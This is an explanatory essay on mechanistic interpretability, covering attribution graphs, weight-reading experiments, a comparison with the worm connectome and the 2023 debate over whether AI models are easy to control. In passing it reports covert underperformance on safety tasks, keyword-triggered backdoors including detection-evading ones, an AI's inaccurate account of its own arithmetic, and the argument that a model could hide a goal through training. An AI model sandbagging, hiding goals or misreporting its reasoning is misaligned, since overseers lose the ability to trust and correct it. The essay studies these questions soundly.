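A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and layers of neurons that process the information at each word. The method replaces the neurons with features and leaves attention alone:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activity that enters and leaves its layers of neurons.
2. Train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce what the neurons do. The training penalizes errors, and it also penalizes having many units active at once. The transcoder's units are the features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million of them, with about 235 active at each word.
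3. Choose one prompt. Put the features in place of the neurons, add a correction for whatever they get wrong, and fix the attention at the values it had in the original run. The output for this prompt now matches the original model's exactly.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
5. Discard the features that have little influence on the output. This usually removes about nine in ten while reducing the share of the behavior explained by 20%.
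6. Label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group those that play the same part.
7. Suppress or activate these groups in the original model and compare the effects with the graph.

The calculation in the fourth step is simple:

contribution = activity of the sending feature × weight between the two features

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 2 to that feature's input. If a "say a capital" feature contributes another 3, the total input is 5. On a prompt that has nothing to do with Texas, the weight is still 0.5, but the "Texas" feature's activity is 0, so it contributes 0. An attribution graph therefore describes what happened on one prompt, and in this respect it is closer to the worm's signal propagation map than to its connectome.

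### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized a similar sentence, or worked out the state and then the capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that promote naming a capital. The two paths met at features that promote "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

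Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. They fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

| Change to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens and "say a capital" barely changes; the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" barely changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something that is not a capital |
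| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most convincing because the swap produced the specific wrong answer that the graph implied, whereas suppressing a feature can disrupt a model in many ways. Troemel, Kimmel and Bargmann used similar logic when they moved the worm's diacetyl receptor to a neuron that triggers avoidance. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the intervention method guarantees some of them. Some of the changes were also unnaturally strong. The researchers suppressed a group by pushing its activity below zero, and they sometimes needed a larger push when they replaced Texas with something other than an American state.

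The method also showed that a model's account of its own work can be wrong. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features gives an estimate near 92, another gives the last digit, 5, and together they produce 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Haiku described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same reasoning.

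Lindsey and colleagues found that the language model Haiku often activated features for a rhyming word before it began the line that would end in that word. When they inserted a different planned word in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had not planned the others or the transcoder had missed the plan.

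### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successful cases, and they warn that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The features are a stand-in for the real neurons, which is one source of error. Ameisen and colleagues tested the stand-in without corrections on a smaller language model with 18 layers. It chose the same next word as the original for 50% of prompts in a set that excluded the easiest cases. When they disturbed the corrected version and the original in the same way, the resulting changes were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. Long chains of steps in a graph are therefore less trustworthy than short ones.

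The first graphs also leave attention unexplained. They show what information the model moved between words but not why. When Haiku supplies the opposite of "small" in French, an important step runs through attention and does not appear in the graph. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added attention to the graphs four months later. Groups at EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have also replicated and extended the original work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

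The most telling problem for anyone who hopes to read a network from its weights is what Ameisen and colleagues call interference. Millions of features share the same channels, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. Such a weight has no effect on anything the model does. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear link to games. To filter these out, they had to add recordings:

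adjusted weight = weight × average(s × r) / average(r)

Here s and r are the activities of the sending and receiving features, averaged over many texts. A weight of 2 becomes 0 if the two are never active together, and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.5 if the sender's activity is always 5 when the receiver is active. With this correction, many more of the top connections made sense. But it relies so heavily on the recordings that it can move a tiny weight to the top of the list, and it handles inhibition poorly. The worm has a similar problem, because many pairs of neurons joined by a synapse show no functional connection.

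### Many explanations of one small network

An explanation can pass its tests and still have rivals that pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes a function called XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, such as

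(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both give the right output for every input, but their intermediate results differ. A mechanistic explanation should establish which steps the network carries out and where.

The researchers tried the field's two main strategies. They first tested every possible subset of the network's parts, kept those that still computed XOR perfectly, and looked for logical steps that fitted each neuron's activity. They found 85 perfect subsets with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each location by intervening on the neurons and checking that the output changed as the algorithm required. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 locations.

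Lappalainen's fly models had the same wiring but different parameter settings, so they could actually work in different ways. Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, explained a single network with one fixed set of weights.

Some of the 45,543 explanations probably reflect redundancy. A network can contain several subsets that would each be enough alone, just as a worm has several pairs of neurons that can guide it toward salt. The hundreds of interpretations of the same subset are harder to dismiss. XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for choosing between interpretations, and networks trained on up to four logical functions at once did have fewer explanations. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the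 last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect subsets.

Nobody knows whether this happens in large language models, where an exhaustive search is impossible. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should show why. They also point out that it may not matter for predicting or controlling a network, since rival explanations can be equally useful for that. It matters more for understanding how the network works.

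*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and a large group that included some of the people behind attribution graphs, divides the work into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. It identifies unsolved problems at every step. Tools that find features leave errors, take a lot of computing to apply to large models, and describe a network's activity more directly than the mechanisms that produce it. The group also wanted harder tests, because researchers had sometimes accepted plausible descriptions that later turned out to be wrong.

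### Newer results from Claude

Anthropic published a more ambitious result in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) explains that the lens measures how a pattern of internal activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts the model is ready to put into words at a given moment.

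These concepts make up a small part of the model's activity but seem to have a special role. In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), once "France" is active among them, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked this part of the activity, Claude still conversed normally but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions. The evidence again came from recording and something like an ablation.

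The idea came from a theory that a small share of the human brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate thought while the rest stays automatic. Two neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache, wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), after several exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and the company revised its report partly in response to their questions. The lens averages over contexts, so, like the worm's map of average responses, it might miss an effect that reverses from one context to another.

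Full access has not made every behavior explainable, even to a model's developer. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI did not find the exact cause of a behavior in one of its models.

### Weights as text

All these methods involve running the network. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported an experiment in which they printed the weights of small networks as text and asked OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra what each network was for. Given only the weights and no tools, Astra named the correct game for all four game-playing networks.

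Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, got the same result in every attempt. Astra's performance fell to chance when they shuffled the weights, so it was evidently using their values. But each network's input was a ten-by-ten game board, with separate labeled channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Training hardly changes the weights from squares that nothing ever occupies, so the first layer is almost a picture of the board, and a person who plots it can see the paddle or the maze.

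The team therefore trained networks on three new games. Astra generally recovered where things were but not how they worked. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine holes and identified the game in all three attempts, but concluded that the player catches moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid has to dodge bullets from a spaceship, and Astra never identified the ship as the source of the bullets. It did better once with a shooting game, inferring that "up" and "down" must fire shots because both actions have strong weights even though the player never leaves the middle row.

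Goworek and colleagues also gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra picked the altered model in 10 of 10 attempts when the gibberish examples had been present throughout training. When the examples came only at the end, it picked correctly in 7 of 10, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or described the gibberish.

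A test of image classifiers had a similar result. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of networks with about 125,000 parameters. One had been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset with four vehicle categories and six animal categories. When Ahmed changed the order of the categories, Claude still found the group of four in its new position, but it named the categories in their usual order and so mistook automobiles and trucks for deer and horses. In a network trained on satellite photographs, it identified the output for trees as frogs. Its calculations near the input and output were mostly correct, but the meanings it assigned came from datasets it already knew. Most of these tests were run only once, and following so many weights by hand may be too much for any reader without a calculator.

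Larger networks seem harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* reports Liu and Yang's finding that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read the weights of tiny networks with about 2,000 parameters. It could not work through several steps of the calculation at once. When the researchers split the job into separate steps and let ordinary code handle the simpler ones, it predicted the networks' outputs with 99% accuracy. They concluded that "the bottleneck is not access to weights but algorithmic composition." A computer can already make the same predictions by running the network, but Kabra and colleagues also trained a reader to find unusual patterns in the weights. It could detect backdoors, which are hidden responses to a particular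 trigger, although it had seen none in training. It caught 94% of networks altered with a standard type of backdoor and wrongly flagged 20% of normal ones. It did less well on a mixture that included backdoors designed to evade detection, and it picked up statistical signs of a backdoor without identifying the mechanism.

Reading the weights worked far better on a network that nobody had trained. Astra can also write weights directly, and Goworek and colleagues asked it for a network that plays the video game Breakout. They then had Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 separately translate the weights into an ordinary program. The two models could use code to analyze the weights but not to run the network. Both programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. They also showed the same strategy, which ignores the bricks: two units track the ball's direction, four predict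 where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

Only about 4% of the weights in Astra's network are nonzero, and its units work like switches. Training gives nearly all of a network's weights nonzero values, most of them small. A trained network can be inspected just as fully as Astra's, so the way Astra's network was organized made the difference.

Repairing a network does not require a unique explanation either. Takehi's group let Astra run a small language model that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced the repetition to one pattern of activity in two layers and removed it, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task. Claude left the internal pattern alone and adjusted the output layer, which raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1%. Much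 of the gain came from making the model's choice of words more random.

### The worm as a comparison

Interpretability has moved faster than worm biology. Researchers traced how a language model produced "Austin" five years after the study of the car detector. Biologists discovered that the worm's AWC neuron excites one of its partners and inhibits another 21 years after the worm's wiring diagram was published. Researchers studying artificial networks can repeat an experiment at will, which Olah counted among his advantages over neuroscientists, and they never have to guess whether a connection excites or inhibits.

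The worm has the advantage of staying the same, so biologists can still build on the touch circuit described in 1985. Claude 3.5 Haiku was five months old when Lindsey and colleagues published their study of it, and Anthropic has since released several generations of newer models, in which researchers have to find the features again.

Chalfie's team used the worm's wiring diagram to choose which interneurons to kill, and Lindsey and colleagues similarly used an attribution graph to choose which groups of features to suppress. An attribution graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so without a shortlist there would have been too much to test. But biologists could see the worm's neurons in micrographs before they recorded from any of them, while interpretability researchers had to record a model's activity first because their features came from the recordings.

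The fullest explanation from weights alone is still the one of Astra's Breakout network, which was written like a program from the start. The closest equivalent in the worm is the prediction about the neuron PDB. It came from the wiring alone, but researchers had to ablate the neuron to learn what form the defect would take.

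## The dispute over whether AI models are white boxes

In 2023 two AI researchers argued that AI models should be much easier to control than brains, because developers can read and change every weight. Critics replied that reading the weights is far from knowing what goes on inside the model. The worm and fly connectomes are relevant to this dispute, but less directly than either side's slogans suggest.

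### Reading and adjusting every weight

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) opposed calls for governments to halt AI research. Nora Belrose, who led interpretability work at the research group EleutherAI, argued that safety depends on feedback. Developers have to notice a fault, choose a correction and apply it, and Belrose thought each step was easier with an AI model than with a child or a pet.

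Belrose called human and animal brains black boxes because people can't observe most of their activity, have no map of their connections, and don't know the strength of each synapse. Parents therefore rely on role models, rewards and punishments, which usually work but sometimes have the opposite effect. Belrose wrote that with full access to a brain, people could calculate exactly which synapses to adjust to get the behavior they wanted.

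Developers already have that access to an AI model, so Belrose called it a white box. They use it in gradient descent, in which a computer measures the error in a network's output and calculates, for all the weights at once, whether raising or lowering each one would reduce the error. The computer then adjusts each weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process until the error stops falling.

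Belrose thought a model could hardly deceive this procedure, because the calculation includes everything inside the model. If a model were secretly planning to kill someone, the plan would not help it score well in training, so gradient descent would probably remove it.

In November 2023 Belrose and Quintin Pope expanded the argument in *AI Is Easy to Control*, which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They added that developers can reset a model's memory and repeat an experiment exactly, and that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next.

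Belrose lists things that people lack for brains, including a map of the connections between neurons. Biologists had made such a map for the worm 37 years earlier, so the worm gives some idea of how much one would help.

### The replies

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, replied after skimming the essay. He agreed that having the weights was a reason for hope, but he saw a huge gap between having them and understanding what they do, and thought interpretability research was too slow to close it. He also worried that researchers who understood a model's workings would probably see how to make it more capable before they saw how to make it safe.

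Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies theories of the brain, had already argued with Belrose about the essay on the pause, which said that people can "analyze and manipulate computer programs however we want at essentially no cost". Byrnes objected to the word "analyze" because interpretability researchers can spend months studying a small part of one model. Belrose answered that running gradient descent costs essentially nothing and is sufficient for good-enough alignment, meaning that the AI pursues the goals its developers intend. Belrose also thought "black box" was a misleading name for neural networks and wanted people to stop using it.

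Byrnes eventually decided that the two terms were causing most of the trouble. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023), he asked both sides to drop them and agree on two facts:

- If a language model answers "apple" and not "banana", finding a satisfying, intuitive reason might take decades of work. If an airplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers could find the reason far sooner.
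- Developers can view every weight and every internal value of a language model, and can run gradient descent on it. Nobody can do this with even a mouse's brain.

Byrnes thought neither fact alone was enough to justify optimism or pessimism. "Decades" now looks too long for some answers, since less than two years later Anthropic's researchers traced much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at "Austin". But they got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so his contrast with the airplane still holds.

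Pope replied that Soares had missed the point, which had almost nothing to do with mechanistic interpretability. Pope meant that optimization works better when it can use a system's internals than when it can't. He wrote that this holds even if the person running the optimization has no idea how the system works.

Pope's reading fits the main example in Belrose's essay, gradient descent, which doesn't require anyone to know what a weight represents. Byrnes's complaint was also fair, because a reader who is told that analysis takes no effort will expect it to produce an explanation.

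### Three claims about access

Someone who calls an AI model a white box could be making any of three claims:

1. Access is understanding. Anyone who can read all of a network's weights already knows how it works.
2. Access puts understanding within reach. Researchers can work out how a network operates by experimenting on it.
3. Access allows control without understanding. Developers can change a network's behavior as they intend without knowing how it produces that behavior.

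Pope and Belrose argued that people can control AI models without understanding them. Soares accepted that people could come to understand the models, and he expected studying artificial networks to have large advantages over neuroscience, but he doubted that this understanding would come in time.

Neither side claimed that having access to a model's internals is the same as understanding them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz came closer to that claim in 2023, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a supplement to a 2025 book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The firm told the US president and later the UK Parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known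 this was false. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the firm's statement, later called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it.

The connectome enters the dispute as an argument by analogy:

1. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm since 1986.
2. The diagram alone did not explain the worm's behavior. For every circuit that biologists now understand well, they also needed ablation, genetics or recordings.
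3. A file of weights is like a wiring diagram in the way that matters here. It specifies the connections between units but doesn't state what the units respond to or what the whole calculation achieves.
4. Therefore, having an AI model's weights is not enough to understand the model.

The conclusion contradicts the claim that having access to a system is the same as understanding it. It leaves open whether experiments could supply what is missing, and it does not address control.

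### Complete access and understanding

The third premise is the weakest, because a connectome lacks the exact signs and strengths that a file of weights contains. *Explanatory power of C. elegans neural models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks how far to trust explanations of the worm's behavior based on models whose signs are unknown. Its preliminary answer is "Weak and highly uncertain." If so, biologists may have failed to explain the worm because they lacked data, and their failure would imply little about a network whose data are complete.

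One possible reply is that signs and strengths would not have been enough. Physiologists knew the signs in the crab's stomach circuit, and simulations of that circuit with identical synapse strengths could still behave differently. Byrnes's *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) gives a case from mammals. While young suckle, oxytocin neurons in the mother's brain fire in synchronized bursts every few minutes, which releases milk. Physiologists needed about 20 years to explain the bursts, partly because no synapses or gap junctions joined the cells. A 2008 computer model reproduced the bursts by simulating chemicals released from the neurons' dendrites, which normally receive signals.

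These cases show that a connectome lacks more than the signs and strengths of connections. This strengthens the objection, because an artificial network's weights and code include all the equivalent information. The worm's connectome is incomplete, so it cannot be used to prove that a complete description of a network would fail to explain that network.

The conclusion of the connectome argument is correct, but the best evidence for it comes from artificial systems. Jonas and Kording had a complete simulation of a processor, but standard neuroscience methods did not reveal how it carried out instructions. Méloux and colleagues had every weight of a tiny XOR network and found tens of thousands of explanations that fitted it. Anthropic can read every weight of its own models, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that a look inside such a system shows "vast matrices of billions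 of numbers", and that exactly how they perform important cognitive tasks isn't obvious.

If Anyone Builds It contrasts language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have said what every number in the program meant, because they had put each one there for a reason. A language model's developers have the same access to its numbers, but training set them, so the developers don't know what each one is for. Astra, like Deep Blue's engineers, knew the purpose of the parts in the Breakout network, having written it directly.

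Byrnes's essay on uploading suggests another flaw in the comparison. He argued that people who build a computer copy of a human brain without understanding the brain can't tell whether they have measured the right things until the copy behaves like the original. An AI developer doesn't have this problem, because running the model's file reproduces its calculation. Interpretability researchers therefore start with a working copy of what they study and lack only the explanation, while biologists are still trying to build a working copy of the worm.

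Some neuroscientists may soon be in the second position. Laboratories have begun to train large AI models on recordings of brain activity, and The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* warns that these models may predict brain activity without making the brain easier to understand. Researchers would then have to explain both the model and the brain.

### Understanding through experiment

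The worm's history partly supports the claim that access puts understanding within reach. Wiring data helped Chalfie's team develop a working account of the touch response before the full diagram was published. Decades later, the functions of more than half of the classes of interneurons remain largely unknown.

Experiments on language models can follow the same pattern. If Anyone Builds It describes a demonstration from December 2024 by the research lab Transluce, on a question that many models got wrong at the time:

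1. Transluce had recorded which texts most strongly activated each position inside a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarize the results in English.
2. The researchers asked the model whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it chose 9.11.
3. They looked up the positions that were most active, especially at the word "bigger". Some of the strongest had summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9.
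4. They suppressed the activity associated with dates and verses, and the model gave the right answer.

The researchers could not have produced this result from the weights alone. They needed recordings to find the cause and an intervention to test it, much as biologists do. Yudkowsky applauded at the end of the demonstration but noted that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

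A common objection to using the worm as a guide to AI is that experiments on it are slow. This is largely correct, and it makes the forty-year figure misleading, because, as The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* points out, recordings of identified neurons are much more recent than the wiring diagram. Interpretability researchers can run far more experiments in a day than a worm laboratory can in a year, so they have good reason to expect faster progress. But if that progress depends on experiments, access alone is not enough.

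That advantage could also shrink. Byrnes pointed out that a future AI might keep changing its weights as it learns, as a brain does, so the results of an experiment would no longer describe it exactly a day later. Belrose replied that developers could include the learning in their tests. They could also save copies, which nobody can do with a brain, but the original would keep changing after each copy was made.

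Another objection is that few people worked on the problem. This is a good explanation for the lack of a complete simulated worm, since a large scientific field does not appear to have tried and failed to build one. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* traces one whole-worm project to New Year's Day 2010, when an engineer, Giovanni Idili, announced on Twitter that his resolution was to simulate all 302 neurons. An earlier simulation had used machine learning to choose values that made the worm respond realistically to a poke, so its values did not all come from biology.

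The objection is much weaker for the worm's circuits. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, a personal essay, says people have tried "pretty hard" to build a worm, counting from Brenner's choice of the animal in the 1960s. That overstates the effort on simulation, but many laboratories have used the wiring diagram to study the worm's behavior, and Bargmann's used it for every experiment. These laboratories had enough people to show that the diagram was useful, but they still had to record from neurons and kill them.

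A shortage of people may affect interpretability too. Soares and Yudkowsky guessed that in early 2025 the field had about 0.1% as many people as the work on making AI more capable, and 0.01% as much money. They also guessed that it was between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needed to be, a range too wide to be much help in estimating how long the rest would take. But the two had once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability, and in 2025 they still favored it, so they probably didn't think understanding AI models was impossible.

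### Control without understanding

The connectome argument does not address Pope and Belrose's claim, because its premises concern what people can explain, and Pope's point was that developers don't need an explanation. A connectome also provides only half of the access Belrose described, since biologists can read it but cannot use it to reset the worm's synapses. Their failure to fully explain the worm in forty years therefore reveals little about what anyone could do with it if they could adjust every synapse.

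A network with two weights shows both the strength of Pope's position and its limit. Suppose that

output = v × a + w × b

where a and b are the inputs, v and w are the weights, and the developer wants an output of 3 when both inputs are 1. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight by

−0.1 × 2 × (output − 3) × input

if the step size is 0.1. When both weights start at 0, the output is 0 and each weight rises by 0.6. The output is now 1.2, so each weight rises by another 0.36, and the process continues until both weights reach 1.5 and the output is 3. The developer gets the desired result without knowing what either input represents.

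Suppose v starts at 2 instead. Both weights again rise by equal amounts, with v stopping at 2.5 and the other weight at 0.5. This network also gives exactly 3 in training. But if a is 1 and b is 0, the network that started from zero gives 1.5 and this one gives 2.5. The two networks have the same training error because the two inputs were always equal during training.

The fly model flyvis is a more realistic case. Its developers could read and adjust every setting, yet some trained versions did the task almost equally well even though one motion-detecting cell preferred the wrong direction. In fairness to Pope and Belrose, the developers could have corrected the cell by including its preference in the training error, but they knew to check it only because physiologists had recorded from living flies.

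Critics of the optimists fear a similar gap in AI models, with more serious consequences. In *Some Quick Thoughts on “AI Is Easy to Control”*, Mikhail Samin (2023), who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, disputes that gradient descent would remove a secret plan. He argues that a capable model could have almost any goal and still score well in training, because it would understand that it needed to. Gradient descent would then improve its ability to score well without changing its goal. Belrose's answer is that gradient descent tends to favor the simplest solution that performs well, and a hidden plan is an extra part that doesn't improve the score. Who is right depends on what training produces in very capable models, which can't be determined from an animal's wiring diagram.

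Biology also offers Belrose some support. An animal's reward system changes its neural circuits by fairly simple rules that require no understanding of the circuits, and Belrose called this a crude natural form of white-box alignment. The dopamine signals in the fly's mushroom body, which weaken particular synapses after a reward or punishment, fit this description. Belrose argued that such systems reliably give people empathy and parental instincts, so similarly simple signals might shape an AI. Byrnes replied that nobody knows the human system's rules, and that developers train language models on adults' preferences, which are not the same as those rules. He also noted that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it, although he suspected this was because the brain's method is much cruder than gradient descent.

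Someone also has to judge the behavior that training is meant to improve. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 statement by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, that current methods depend on people's ability to supervise AI and would not work on systems much smarter than their supervisors. Full access to the weights would not help people supervise such systems, because gradient descent reduces whatever error people specify, even if they specify it based on a mistaken judgment. Pope and Belrose expected each generation of AI to help supervise the next. Samin thought they still needed to argue that a less capable system can control a much more capable one.

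Developers control much of their models' behavior without being able to explain it, as the success of ordinary training shows. They have more trouble controlling behavior that their training and tests don't measure.
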